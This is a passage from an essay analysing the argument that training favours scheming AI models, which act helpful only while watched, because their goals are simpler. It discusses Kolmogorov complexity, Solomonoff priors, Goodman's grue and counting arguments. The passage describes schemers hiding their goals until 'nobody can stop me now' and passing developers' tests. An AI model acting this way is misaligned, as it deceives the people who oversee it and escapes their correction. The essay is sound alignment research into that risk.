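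Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and carries out the policy anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann then ask whether a preference for short descriptions would pick out the sensible pairs. They argue that it wouldn't. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can get the policy by running one on the other, which takes very little extra code:

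K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant,

where K is the length of the shortest program. So if a schemer's whole algorithm is short, its conduct has a short description too, namely that algorithm. "Help else gold" looks long beside "gold" partly because the little vocabulary in the table has no words for planning.

In the other direction, it takes little extra code to turn a policy π into a planner and a reward function that produce it. One such pair has an empty reward function and a planner that carries out π. Another has a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 for whatever π would do and 0 for anything else. These pairs are among the shortest that fit the person's behavior, but they are poor accounts of what the person wants. Every pair also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the reward function is negated and the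 planner does as badly as possible by it. For example, someone who seeks gold competently behaves the same way as someone who hates gold but does as badly as possible at avoiding it.

This matters for the argument about schemers because the length of a goal depends on where one draws the line between the goal and the planner. Hubinger rules out the strange pairs by assuming that all the models share one good planner, but the argument then depends heavily on that assumption. Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who cannot look inside a person, researchers can look inside a network, and they may or may not find a natural place to draw the line. Carlsmith notes that talk of re-writing a network's algorithm usually assumes that the algorithm has a more abstract description than a copy of the network, and he wonders how well simplicity arguments would hold up without this assumption. If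 no such description exists, the network may have no separate goal whose length could be measured.

### Is Language B contrived?

An obvious objection is that anyone can win an argument about simplicity by making up a word for the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their theorem fails in a language that writes the sensible pair as "0" and makes every other pair extremely long. They say that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. As a stopgap, they count a language as reasonable if a few basic operations, such as running a planner on a reward function, add only a few bits. This test excludes the "0" language but not Language B, because one extra word for helpfulness would hardly affect those operations.

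Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* how general the difficulty is. For any assignment of probabilities, there is a code that gives something with probability P a description of about log₂(1/P) bits. More probable things therefore get shorter descriptions, just as Carlsmith's trivial simplicity counts them as simpler by definition. Ebtekar et al. conclude that simplicity looks like "a catch-all term for any possible preference we have".

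Their main example also suggests a way to recognise a contrived description. A learner has to guess a function on the numbers from 0 to 18, in arithmetic that starts again at 0 after 18. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fit these observations, but the first sends 0 to 0 and the second sends 0 to 9. Each belongs to a family of 361 functions, so family size does not favour either one. However, a learner could settle on the first function after a single observation, and could single out the second only after all three, because it equals x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), a formula built from the three observed inputs.

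By that standard, a vocabulary is suspect if someone could only have chosen it after deciding what it should favour. Language B fails because it includes "help" to reverse the odds. Language A is hardly better, because it includes "gold" and "forever" to suit the schemer's goal. A fair comparison would use a vocabulary that existed before anyone asked the question.

Scorzato's requirement about direct measurement puts the swapped vocabulary at a disadvantage, at least for human observers. Someone who sees a model write useful code can tell that it is helping. To tell whether it is being helg or golp, she also has to know whether the developers are watching, just as a grue detector needs a clock. If she doesn't know, what she saw could be either. Language B doesn't have this disadvantage, because "help" does not mention watching. But the requirement doesn't support "gold forever" either, since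 no single measurement could cover gold that nobody has dug up yet.

Goodman himself judged a word by its record of use. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) applies his riddle to machine learning and adds that, for all we know, the record behind "green" is an arbitrary accident of history. A network's history may be just as accidental and still help us predict how its training will go.

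Ebtekar and his co-authors build such a history into the measure of length. They propose measuring descriptions from an "information vantage point", which is everything the learner already has access to. Someone who wants to convey the text of *Hamlet* can send the whole play, a compressed file, or a command that downloads it. If the reader knows the play by heart, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. They say that for a network that has already learned to predict a huge amount of text, the vantage point may include the training data or the weights.

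From there, a short word for helpfulness would be no more contrived than the title of a play. But a network trained on text about helpful assistants has also been trained on stories about machines that want to turn everything into paperclips, so the description of the schemer's goal may get shorter too. Ebtekar and colleagues also describe an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, so their theory can show that Language B is legitimate, but not that real training would use it.

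### Could a network have a word for helpfulness?

Carlsmith observes that people find "threat" a simple concept but not "hydrogen", plausibly because threats mattered far more to our ancestors. He argues that if concepts that matter in training similarly become simpler for a network, this should simplify the intended goal as well as the schemer's, because what the developers ask for comes up throughout training.

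Some machine-learning researchers hope for this. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the hope that human feedback comes so close to encouraging human values that the "most parsimonious fit" is for the model to adopt the intended behaviour. It also conjectures that what a language model already knows could help it overcome errors in the feedback. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes putting the desired character into the text that a model learns from at the start, on the idea that building on a character developed all along should be simpler and more robust than constructing one at the end. This is in effect an attempt to give the network Language B's word early.

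*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an experiment on green and grue. The researchers taught language models habits such as mentioning goblins, and every training example for a given model came with the same system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question. "Mention goblins" and "mention goblins under this prompt" therefore fitted the training data equally well. Sometimes the habit spread to other prompts. Across 120 trained models, it stayed confined to the training prompt more often when that prompt had put the model in a state far from its default one, that of a helpful assistant. The correlation was 0.72 for one family of models and 0.59 for the other.

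They could also change the outcome with earlier training. In one test, they trained a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would with no system prompt, then taught it a habit under the playful prompt. For the habit of agreeing with users' wrong answers, the earlier training reduced the gap between the rate under that prompt and the average rate under others from 26.0 percentage points to 5.6. For goblins, the gap fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. Whether the uniform rule or the conditional one was simpler therefore varied between networks and depended partly on earlier training. However, these were small models that could read their context directly from the prompt, whereas a schemer has to work out for itself whether anyone is watching.

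Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, use Goodman's term "projectability" for how far a few examples of good conduct will spread. They trained a model on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half good responses to a single kind of harmful request, such as requests for help with harassment. The model became safer across many other kinds of harmful request. They repeated this with four ethical outlooks, and some spread better than others. They hypothesize that an outlook spreads well when the model has a robust representation of it from pretraining. If they are right, a network may have a word for some kinds of goodness and need a long phrase for others.

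Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for something like the word itself. They had three language models play up to 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the models' internal activity. The main direction along which this activity varied ran from fantastical characters to ones like the helpful assistant, and the activity during the models' default behaviour lay almost at the assistant end. Pushing the activity toward that end reinforced helpful and harmless behaviour. They could examine an earlier version of only one model, from before any training as an assistant, and they found nearly the same direction in it.

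A single direction with so many effects is a good candidate for a short word. But Lu and colleagues also found that training ties models only loosely to the assistant end of the direction, and that long emotional conversations can pull them away from it. They found the direction by comparing how models behave in different roles, and a schemer would play the assistant's role as well as it could. So the word may stand for the conduct that honest models and schemers share during training.

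## Do the theorems on shortest programs make the choice of language harmless?

In Language B, a single new word was enough to make the intended goal simpler than the schemer's. Computer scientists have a standard answer to this kind of trick. They measure something's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and they can prove that switching to another programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount. But that amount can be much larger than the difference in complexity between two goals.

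### Shortest programs and Solomonoff's prior

Let U be a universal machine, one that can imitate any other computer, and suppose that its programs and outputs are strings of 0s and 1s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on U is

Kᵤ(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x.

A string of a million zeros has low complexity on any familiar machine, because a short program can print a zero a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, since no program much shorter than the list of tosses will print it.

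Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Any program that prints x gives an upper limit on x's complexity, but to prove that the program is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those will run for a very long time without printing anything, and no general method can tell which would eventually print x.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used program lengths to assign probabilities before any evidence comes in. Suppose U is fed a series of coin tosses instead of a program. The tosses match a given program of L bits with probability 2⁻ᴸ. Solomonoff's prior probability for a string x, written Pᵤ(x), is the chance that U's output begins with x. It is the sum of 2⁻ᴸ over all the programs that produce such an output, leaving out any that only add unused bits to the end of another. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that this gives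 more probability to strings with shorter programs and to strings with more programs. These probabilities depend on U, whether or not short programs deserve more belief.

### The invariance theorem

The invariance theorem limits how much they depend on it. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a number c₁ such that

Kᵤ(x) ≤ Kᵥ(x) + c₁ for every string x.

The number c₁ depends on the two machines but not on x. Müller (2010) gives a short proof of the theorem in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. Since U is universal, some translator program t makes U treat the rest of its input exactly as V would. Putting t in front of the shortest program for x on V gives a program that makes U print x, and its length is Kᵥ(x) plus the length of t. The shortest program for x on U cannot be longer than this, so the theorem holds with c₁ equal to the length of t.

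The same reasoning with the machines swapped gives Kᵥ(x) ≤ Kᵤ(x) + c₂, where c₂ is the length of a translator that lets V imitate U.

These two inequalities show when a ranking is safe. Let S be a description of the schemer's goal and H a description of the intended goal, and suppose that S is simpler on U by g bits, so that Kᵤ(H) − Kᵤ(S) = g. Moving to V can shorten H by at most c₁ bits and lengthen S by at most c₂ bits:

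Kᵥ(H) ≥ Kᵤ(H) − c₁

Kᵥ(S) ≤ Kᵤ(S) + c₂

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

Kᵥ(H) − Kᵥ(S) ≥ g − (c₁ + c₂).

So the theorem guarantees that the schemer's goal is still the simpler one on V only if g is greater than c₁ + c₂.

This is a worst case, and a ranking with a smaller gap may well hold on V too. If the shortest description of each goal on V goes through the translator, both descriptions grow by the same amount and their order stays the same. The order can change only if V has a shortcut that U lacks for one of the goals.

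Müller shows how easy it is to build a shortcut. An ordinary universal machine needs a program of about a million bits to print a string s that records a million coin tosses. A second machine prints s if its program is "0", and if its program begins with "1", it passes the remaining bits to the ordinary machine. The second machine is therefore universal too. It needs only one bit to print s, and one bit more than the ordinary machine for everything else. Müller observes that "all the universal computers are created equal" in this theory, even though the second machine looks rigged.

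If s is a full statement of what developers want from an AI system, the same construction gives a universal machine on which the intended goal takes one bit, however complicated it is. This repeats the Language B example with a real universal machine instead of eight words. The invariance theorem still holds, because a translator that lets the ordinary machine simulate the rigged one has to contain s, so the constant is always at least as large as the gap that the rigging closed.

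In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) explains why "up to a constant" can mislead. If we fix two machines and consider longer and longer strings, the difference between the complexities they assign becomes negligible relative to the string's length. But if we fix the string before choosing the machines, the difference can be anything. The argument about schemers compares two particular goals, so the theorem doesn't limit how much the choice of language can affect the comparison unless we restrict which machines count.

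### How long real translators are

The constants may be small for the languages that people actually use. In lambda calculus, every program is a function built out of other functions, and binary lambda calculus writes these functions as strings of bits. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) gives very compact interpreters for such languages and uses them to give numerical values for several limits on program length.

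An interpreter is a program that runs programs written in some language, so it does the translator's job. Tromp wrote an interpreter for binary lambda calculus in 650 bytes of C and entered it in the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs. An interpreter for binary lambda calculus written in the language itself takes only 232 bits. Justine Tunney (2022) wrote one in 383 bytes of machine code for ordinary PC processors. The table gives these sizes in bits and adds two interpreters written in binary lambda calculus, one for Brainfuck, a language designed to be tiny, and one for a version of Lisp with many extra features.

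| Language that the interpreter runs | Language that it is written in | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Binary lambda calculus | Binary lambda calculus | 232 |
| Brainfuck | Binary lambda calculus | 893 |
| Binary lambda calculus | PC machine code | 3,064 |
| Binary lambda calculus | C | 5,200 |
| Lisp, with many features | Binary lambda calculus | 163,654 |

These figures are upper limits, since someone may find a shorter interpreter. Each interpreter also translates in only one direction, and guaranteeing that a ranking carries over requires translators in both. To be sure that a ranking in binary lambda calculus also holds in Brainfuck, we would need the shortest programs to differ in length by more than 893 bits plus the length of a translator going the other way.

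Hubinger left open whether the schemer's advantage is ten bits or ten thousand, and one rough estimate puts it at about 50 bits inside a real network. If the gap is 50 bits in binary lambda calculus, the theorem allows the intended goal to be more than 800 bits shorter than the schemer's in Brainfuck. We have no particular reason to think that Brainfuck has a shortcut for helpfulness, so the ranking would probably survive, but that conclusion would rest on what we know about Brainfuck and not on the theorem. A gap of ten thousand bits might be large enough for the theorem to guarantee the same ranking in a pair of very small languages.

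A constant number of bits can also make a large difference to probabilities. If each extra bit halves a model's probability, 893 bits change the odds by a factor of about 10²⁶⁹. In a 2021 discussion of Solomonoff's prior, Carlsmith compared the defence that an error is "only finite" to a student's excuse that she would have finished her homework in some finite amount of time, which leaves open how much time she needed.

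### Why more data does not help

Defenders of Solomonoff's method usually answer that evidence corrects a bad choice of machine. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that the choice matters only when the data are short. Even then, they add, one can largely avoid the problem by first giving the predictor what people already know, up to the whole of science. Wei Dai makes a more modest case in a comment on Benya's *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (2014). He grants that the choice of machine seems arbitrary, but suggests that the prior was meant only to be close enough to the right one, whatever that is, for the two to make the same predictions after enough observations.

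This answer has a theorem behind it. Any program for V becomes a program for U if we add a translator of c₁ bits, so

Pᵤ(x) ≥ 2⁻ᶜ¹ × Pᵥ(x) for every string x.

This means that neither U's prior nor V's rules out anything the other allows. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two such predictors will almost surely come to agree about the future as they see more of the same data, meaning that both give zero probability to their failing to agree.

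Neth illustrates this with Goodman's emeralds, writing 0 for each green emerald and 1 for each blue one. After ten zeros, someone who uses a natural machine expects another zero. Someone who uses a machine Neth calls "gruesome", on which ten zeros followed by ones is the simpler string, expects a one. If the eleventh emerald is green, the second person has to revise. She may then expect a switch at the twelfth emerald or the hundredth, but a fixed machine has short programs for only so many switch points, so in the long run she too will expect green. Before she sees the eleventh emerald, though, the theorem gives her no reason to expect green. Neth grants that long-run agreement may have some value, but notes that it does not solve Goodman's problem.

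What this means for schemers is an inference from the first premise of the argument about them, and not a result from the literature on Solomonoff's prior. Suppose that training picks between models as a Bayesian would, starting with a probability of 2⁻ᴸ for a model of length L. Then

odds after training = odds before training × (probability of the observed behaviour from a schemer ÷ probability of the same behaviour from an honest model).

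The first premise is that the two kinds of model behave equally well in training. If they behave in the same way, the fraction in brackets is 1 however long training lasts, so the odds in the schemer's favour stay at their starting value. If the schemer is g bits shorter on U, that value is 2ᵍ to 1 on U and some other value on V.

The convergence theorem still holds here. It implies that people with different machines will come to agree about how the model will behave in training, but they still disagree about what it will do afterwards. Data on its later behavior would separate the two hypotheses, but the first such data might be the schemer's attempt to gain power. Rathmanner and Hutter's suggestion about prior knowledge is more useful. If researchers had trained many earlier networks and found out which goals they really learned, that record would help to forecast the next one. But it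 would be evidence about SGD, and the appeal to simplicity was supposed to work without such evidence.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove something similar about an agent. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that starts from a Solomonoff-style prior and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. They pick an arbitrary rule of conduct and construct a prior they call "dogmatic". It gives most of its weight to a world that is normal as long as the agent follows the rule, but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. An agent that follows the rule sees exactly what it would see in a normal world, so it never learns that breaking the rule would not really end its rewards.

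With one choice of numbers, the odds in favour of the punishing world start and stay at 100 to 1. The agent then expects a reward of less than 0.01 from breaking the rule, so it keeps to the rule as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the task is to predict bits and the rule gets only every third bit right. The agent obeys it for ever and does worse than someone who guesses at random. Yet this prior comes from a legitimate universal machine. Unlimited data don't remove its bias because, as in the case of schemers, the two hypotheses agree about everything in the data.

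Another difficulty with relying on convergence is that nobody can compute Solomonoff's prior. Any real system can at best approximate it, and Neth shows that the approximations may never come to agree. His proof uses a trick due to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build an endless sequence by always writing down the opposite of the bit it predicts. A computer can also generate this sequence, but the predictor never does better than guessing on it. So every computable predictor gives zero probability to some computable sequence. Two approximations can give zero probability to different sequences, and Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not cover predictors that differ in this way. The approximations may even move towards complete disagreement as they receive more of the same data.

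Neth concludes that a defender can appeal to convergence or to approximation, but not to both. One could reply that the approximation is only a tool for reporting probabilities that come from the ideal prior. Neth doubts that a physical system can have an ideal prior that it cannot compute. SGD is computable, so anyone who treats it as an approximation to Solomonoff's method has to say which machine's version of that method it approximates. Sterkenburg adds that every computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of universal machine.

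### The search for a natural machine

If evidence cannot make up for a bad choice of machine, we need a way to choose a good one. Müller's rigged machine needs one bit to imitate the ordinary machine, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it. This suggests a test, because unnatural machines may in general be the ones that are hard to imitate.

Müller turned this idea into a random walk. After a universal computer reads one bit, it treats the rest of its input as some computer would, possibly a different one from before. Feeding it random bits therefore produces a walk from computer to computer. The rigged machine turns into the ordinary one as soon as it reads a "1", but the ordinary one turns into the rigged one only after a very long and particular series of bits. Müller hoped that the walk would eventually spend a fixed share of its time at each computer, with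 most of it at natural ones. One could then average complexity over all computers, weighted by those shares, without having to choose a machine.

He proved that the walk has no long-run shares to use as weights, because it can leave a computer and never return. He constructed an infinite series of universal computers, each of which turns into the next with a probability that quickly approaches one. The chance that a walk starting at the first of them never comes back is at least ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × …, which is about 0.29.

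Some smaller collections of computers do have such shares, but then someone has to choose the collection. Müller also showed that there is always more than one candidate. If a collection works, then applying the same reversible code to everything its computers print gives another collection that works equally well but assigns the old probabilities to different strings. He compares this to renaming the things that the strings describe. For example, one could describe the state of a box of gas by listing the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and the two lists are different strings that may differ in complexity. Someone also has to decide how to write a goal as a string of bits.

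Goodman's swap of "green" and "grue" is a renaming of this kind. So is the vocabulary that swaps the description of a steadily helpful model with that of a schemer, which is helpful only when watched. Müller concludes that the constants cannot be eliminated, but his theorems cover only his own construction and close variants. His wider conclusion rests on the argument about renaming. That argument convincingly shows that mathematics alone cannot identify the right machine, but it does not rule out using outside evidence to favor a particular language, such as facts about how a network stores concepts.

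Leike and Hutter consider a simpler requirement, which is to accept only machines that have short translators to and from an agreed reference machine. They object that the choice of reference machine is just as arbitrary. The requirement would also exclude only some harmful biases, mainly those of machines with shortcuts for complicated things. By their figures, the machine behind the dogmatic prior in the example above can imitate the reference machine with a translator of only 7 bits. The translator in the other direction has to contain the rule of conduct, so it is long if the rule is complicated, but it could be fairly short if the rule is something like "do nothing".

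Sterkenburg (2016) questioned whether Solomonoff's prior is about simplicity, arguing that its apparent preference for simple things is better understood as the assumption that a computable process generates the data. In a later survey, he explains that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing how much weight to give each hypothesis at the start. Calling a hypothesis simple on some machine is then close to what Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity, where "simple" just means "probable beforehand".

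Sterkenburg therefore writes that arguments for a natural machine "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases". This is a serious objection to a theory that was supposed to work without special assumptions. It is less serious for the argument about schemers, because SGD certainly has an inductive bias. A machine that matched that bias would be the right one to use whether or not it was natural, but we could find it only by studying SGD.

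### Rigged machines and simplicity realism

In 2021, Carlsmith asked whether one might choose a machine that gives sensible answers. The danger is that one can get any answer by choosing the right machine. Someone who wants to predict that his desk is about to turn into an elephant can build a machine whose shortest programs print that prediction.

At least one person Carlsmith spoke to still thought it reasonable to choose a language deliberately. The laws of physics seem to be fairly short when written in Python, which might be a reason to measure simplicity with a machine like Python. Carlsmith found this odd, because a prior is supposed to come before the evidence, and our knowledge of physics is evidence. He allowed that the difference may be less clear than it looks, since a person who starts with some other machine and then learns physics will come to favour programs that begin by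 imitating Python, and will end up judging simplicity in much the same way.

Another option is to allow only machines that are themselves simple, but if simplicity means having a short program, we again have to choose a machine on which to measure the program's length. Avoiding this circle requires a kind of simplicity that doesn't depend on any machine. Carlsmith calls the view that there is such a thing simplicity realism. On a strong version of it, most sufficiently intelligent beings could agree about what is simple, even if they lived in very different worlds. Carlsmith finds this "a bit much". He worries that realists mistake how evolved human brains handle information for a deep fact about reality, though he doesn't rule out that they are right.

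The best argument for realism is that rigged machines don't arise by accident. People have designed programming languages for many different purposes, and none of the well-known ones has a one-bit command that prints a million particular coin tosses. The small languages in the table can run one another's programs by adding a few hundred or a few thousand bits. So if two things differ in complexity by a million bits, practically every language in use will rank them the same way, and it would be strange to call that ranking a matter of taste. The success of short laws in physics also supports realism, since nobody designed Python to make those laws short.

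A realist can also object that Müller's rigged machine has a useless part, since it would still be universal without the special command for s. This objection doesn't work against a machine that renames its outputs. To us, that machine is an ordinary one with an extra recoding step at the end, but to someone who grew up with it, ours has the extra step. The agreement among existing languages is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their designers were all humans who had learned much the same mathematics.

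Despite these objections, large differences in complexity are objective for most practical purposes, because only a rigged machine would reverse them. Small differences depend on the language. How much this helps the argument about schemers depends on how an honest model stores its goal. If the goal had to contain a complete statement of human values, the gap in complexity between it and the schemer's goal could be hundreds of thousands of bits, and the schemer's goal would be simpler in almost any language that people use. But Hubinger himself expects real goals to be pointers to concepts that the model already has. In that case the gap may be only a few dozen bits, and which goal is simpler could differ between two ordinary languages.

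## Is a goal's simplicity evidence that training will produce it?

Even if everyone agreed on a language for describing goals, and the schemer's goal were shorter in it, someone would still have to show that training is more likely to produce a short goal. People often rely here on Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations, but this can mean either that simple theories are more likely to be true or that training tends to produce simple models. The first claim is about the world and the second is about SGD, so either could hold without the other. For example, SGD could favor simple models even if most true theories were complicated.

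Both claims are empty if "simple" only means "probable", which Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity. He adds that the argument about schemers concerns the simplicity of the algorithm inside a model, rather than the simplicity of the hypothesis that SGD selects a schemer. A short hypothesis can describe a very long algorithm, as in "the network has memorised the phone book".

### Goals have nothing to be true to

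If patterns in the real world tend to be simple, a training method that favours simple models will produce models that predict better. That could explain why SGD has such a bias and why it works so well. Carlsmith notes that this explanation does not extend easily to goals. A network's belief about where a coin is can match the coin's position, but its goal of getting coins doesn't have to match anything. Unless some form of moral realism is true, there are no "true goals" that a simpler goal would be more likely to match. To favour simple goals for the same reason, SGD would have to resemble a person who thinks there are no moral facts but still prefers a simple morality because simple theories do well where there are facts.

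There are such people, so a bias can spread beyond the area where it is useful. SGD adjusts all parameters by the same rule, whether they encode beliefs or goals. Carlsmith's point therefore shows only that good predictions are weaker evidence about a network's goals than about its beliefs, not that the bias doesn't affect goals.

Carlsmith prefers the explanation that a simple goal leaves more parameters free for other uses. This avoids the problem because it applies to goals as well as beliefs, but it also means that the advantage of a simple goal is only as large as the value of the parameters it saves.

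### What could justify Occam's razor?

The philosopher Elliott Sober has argued that Occam's razor has no single, general justification, and that simplicity counts as evidence only when assumptions about the subject make it relevant. Suppose two students hand in identical essays. Copying from one source is a simpler explanation than writing independently, and it also makes the match far more probable. In other cases simplicity helps with prediction. A curve with many adjustable numbers will fit random errors in the data, so a curve with fewer often does better on new data.

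Neither justification helps the argument about schemers, because honest models and schemers fit the training data equally well and would do equally well on new data of the same kind.

Another philosopher, Kevin Kelly, defends Occam's razor without claiming that simple theories are more likely to be true. Suppose a scientist wants to know whether a relationship is a straight line or a very slight curve. If she says "straight" until the data show a bend, she will change her mind at most once. If she says "curved" too early, she may have to switch to "straight" when no bend appears, then back to "curved" when better instruments find one. Starting with the simplest theory therefore reduces the worst-case number of reversals. This is a good reason to guess "straight" first, but it doesn't establish how likely that guess is to be right. It also relies on later data to correct her, and training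 may never provide the data that would distinguish a schemer from an honest model.

Hubinger's justification is empirical. He thinks that real data follow something like a simplicity prior, meaning that simple patterns are more common. A training method can generalise, or do well on examples it has not seen, only to the extent that it shares this prior. Neural networks generalise well, so he concludes that SGD must favour simple models. Larger networks generalise even better, so he infers that they are more strongly biased towards simplicity.

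He is right that a learner needs some bias. There are eight ways to assign "yes" or "no" to three inputs. Once a learner has seen the answers for two inputs, two of the eight remain, and they disagree about the third input. If all eight were equally likely at first, the learner could only guess the third answer. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) cites a general theorem to this effect and concludes that a bias towards simplicity helps only if the functions behind the data are simple in a similar sense. On more random data, the same bias would probably do harm.

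So the success of neural networks shows that their bias suits the data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) suggests using what we know about the bias to learn about the data. But that success doesn't show that the bias favours whatever is short in a language where "gold forever" is short. A network can predict pictures, speech and text very well under any ranking of goals that leaves those predictions unchanged. The paper also describes simplicity as only one of many biases that networks probably have.

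### Does "simple" only repeat "likely"?

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope respond to Carlsmith's report and put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They object, among other things, that the simplicity argument is circular. A short description implies a high probability if the language is efficient, meaning that it gives short codes to likely hypotheses. But then "simpler" just means "more likely", and we can't use our intuitions about simplicity to judge what is likely.

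For example, suppose Alice thinks that training will produce an honest model with probability ½, a reward-seeker with probability ¼ and a schemer with probability ¼. Her most efficient code gives the honest model 1 bit and the others 2 bits each. Bob thinks the schemer has probability ½ and the others ¼ each, so his code gives the schemer 1 bit. Both can truthfully say that the model they consider most likely has the shortest description, but neither has learned anything from the code, because they based it on forecasts they had already made.

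A defender of the argument can avoid circularity by choosing a language before making any forecast. "Short in Python" does not mean "likely", so the claim that SGD favours models that are short in Python is not true by definition and needs evidence. Belrose and Pope accept arguments that appeal to biases researchers observe in training or derive from theory, though they think the current evidence points against scheming. Their charge of circularity therefore defeats an argument based on intuitions about simplicity but not one based on measurements.

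A theorem might seem to show, without any measurements, that training favours simpler goals. According to the theorem, any probability distribution over infinitely many programs must eventually favour shorter ones. At most a million programs can each have a probability of one in a million or more, because otherwise the total would exceed 1. Every program longer than the longest of these must therefore have a probability below one in a million. The same reasoning works for any smaller probability, so the highest probability a program can have falls towards zero as programs get longer.

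Carlsmith remarks that this constraint is nearly vacuous, though it looks substantive. A distribution could give 99% of the probability to a single program a billion bits long and still satisfy the theorem, so the theorem doesn't show which of two particular programs, such as a schemer and an honest model, is more probable. The proof doesn't depend on length either. If we put all the programs in an endless list, in any order, the same reasoning shows that the distribution must eventually favour programs near the start. The theorem also doesn't apply to a particular neural network, which has only finitely many possible settings because it has a fixed number of parameters, each with limited precision.

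### Would the same reasoning predict overfitting?

Belrose and Pope mainly criticise the counting argument for scheming, according to which training will probably produce a schemer because far more goals would lead a model to scheme than to be honest. They reply with a parody about overfitting, which happens when a network fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. Far more functions overfit than generalise, because a function that overfits can do almost anything outside the training set. By the same logic, training should almost always produce a network that overfits.

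Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, from 0 to 19,998. The number of functions from problems to answers is therefore

19,999¹⁰⁰’⁰⁰⁰’⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.10 × 10⁴³⁰’¹⁰⁰’⁸²⁸.

About 2.75 × 10⁴³⁰’⁰⁹⁶’⁵⁶¹ functions get all 992 training problems right. Roughly one in 10¹⁸⁵’⁰⁰⁰’⁰⁰⁰ of these also gets more than half of the other problems right. Networks do learn to add, which they would never do if training picked among these functions at random.

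Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on new examples. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on some held-out examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but got less than 53% of the test examples right, when guessing would get 50%. Networks trained with ordinary SGD got 98.5% right, although there were bad networks close to the path SGD took through parameter space.

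A second parody targets the simplicity argument. Outside the training set, a network that overfits can do something very simple, such as always answering 0, while a network that generalises has to keep doing complicated things. By this reasoning, overfitting is simpler, so SGD should favour it.

This second parody is weaker. Carlsmith replied that it does not seem simple to fit the training data and then switch to a completely different function. In the addition example, a program that adds correctly on the training problems and answers 0 everywhere else has to encode which problems were in the training set. If someone chose the 992 problems at random from the 100 million, specifying them takes about 18,000 bits, which a program that always adds doesn't need.

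A schemer also needs a condition for when to switch, but that condition may be much simpler. "Nobody can stop me now" is a short condition for a model that already represents the world well, while a random list of sums has no short description. So simplicity can be strong evidence against overfitting but only weak evidence against scheming.

Hubinger objected that the first parody counts functions when it should count the programs that compute them. A simple function has an enormous number of programs, because one can pad a short program for it with any amount of material that has no effect. Suppose every program is a file of N bits, and the computer ignores any bits it does not need. If 300 bits are enough for a program that adds numbers, the other N − 300 bits can be anything, so at least 2ᴺ⁻³⁰⁰ files add correctly.

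A program that memorises the training set as a table needs about 18,000 bits for the problems and 14,000 for the answers, which leaves N − 32,000 bits free. Whether the computer ignores these bits or uses them to answer other problems, 2ᴺ⁻³²⁰⁰⁰ of the N-bit files begin with the table. Files containing programs that add outnumber them by at least 2³¹⁷⁰⁰ to 1. If we count programs, we should therefore expect the network to generalise.

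The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes concludes, in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, that the counting and simplicity arguments are the same argument. In the counting version, "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on far outnumber "the goal is helpfulness". The simplicity version is that a program is shorter if it doesn't have to specify anything after "the goal is", and whatever bits happen to come next then become its goal.

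In the eight-word Language A, the intended goal took 12 bits, so random bits after "the goal is" would specify it about once in 2¹² = 4,096 tries. This version of the argument works only if almost every goal would lead a model to behave well in training, but no particular schemer's goal has to be short. Byrnes accepts that it provides negligible evidence if other reasons rule out that sort of scheming. The argument also depends on the language. In Language B, the intended goal took only 3 bits and would come up once in 8 tries.

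Belrose and Pope's essay had already objected that Solomonoff's method is purely theoretical and that neural networks look nothing like it. In the discussion that followed, Hubinger agreed that one should ideally count the parameter settings of real networks, but said that researchers don't understand those well enough to do it. His reply therefore shows that counting doesn't have to predict overfitting, but not that schemers outnumber honest models among the settings SGD can reach.

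Neural networks' success at avoiding overfitting is also a poor guide to whether they will scheme. Developers can detect overfitting by testing a network on new examples, and they have spent decades discarding methods that fail this test, but a competent schemer would pass it.

### Equal chances for what?

Counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which says that we should give possibilities equal probabilities if we have no reason to expect one more than another. This principle is difficult to apply because we can divide up the same possibilities in different ways. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave a famous example. He imagined a triangle with equal sides inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle. He then asked how likely a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is to be longer than the triangle's sides.

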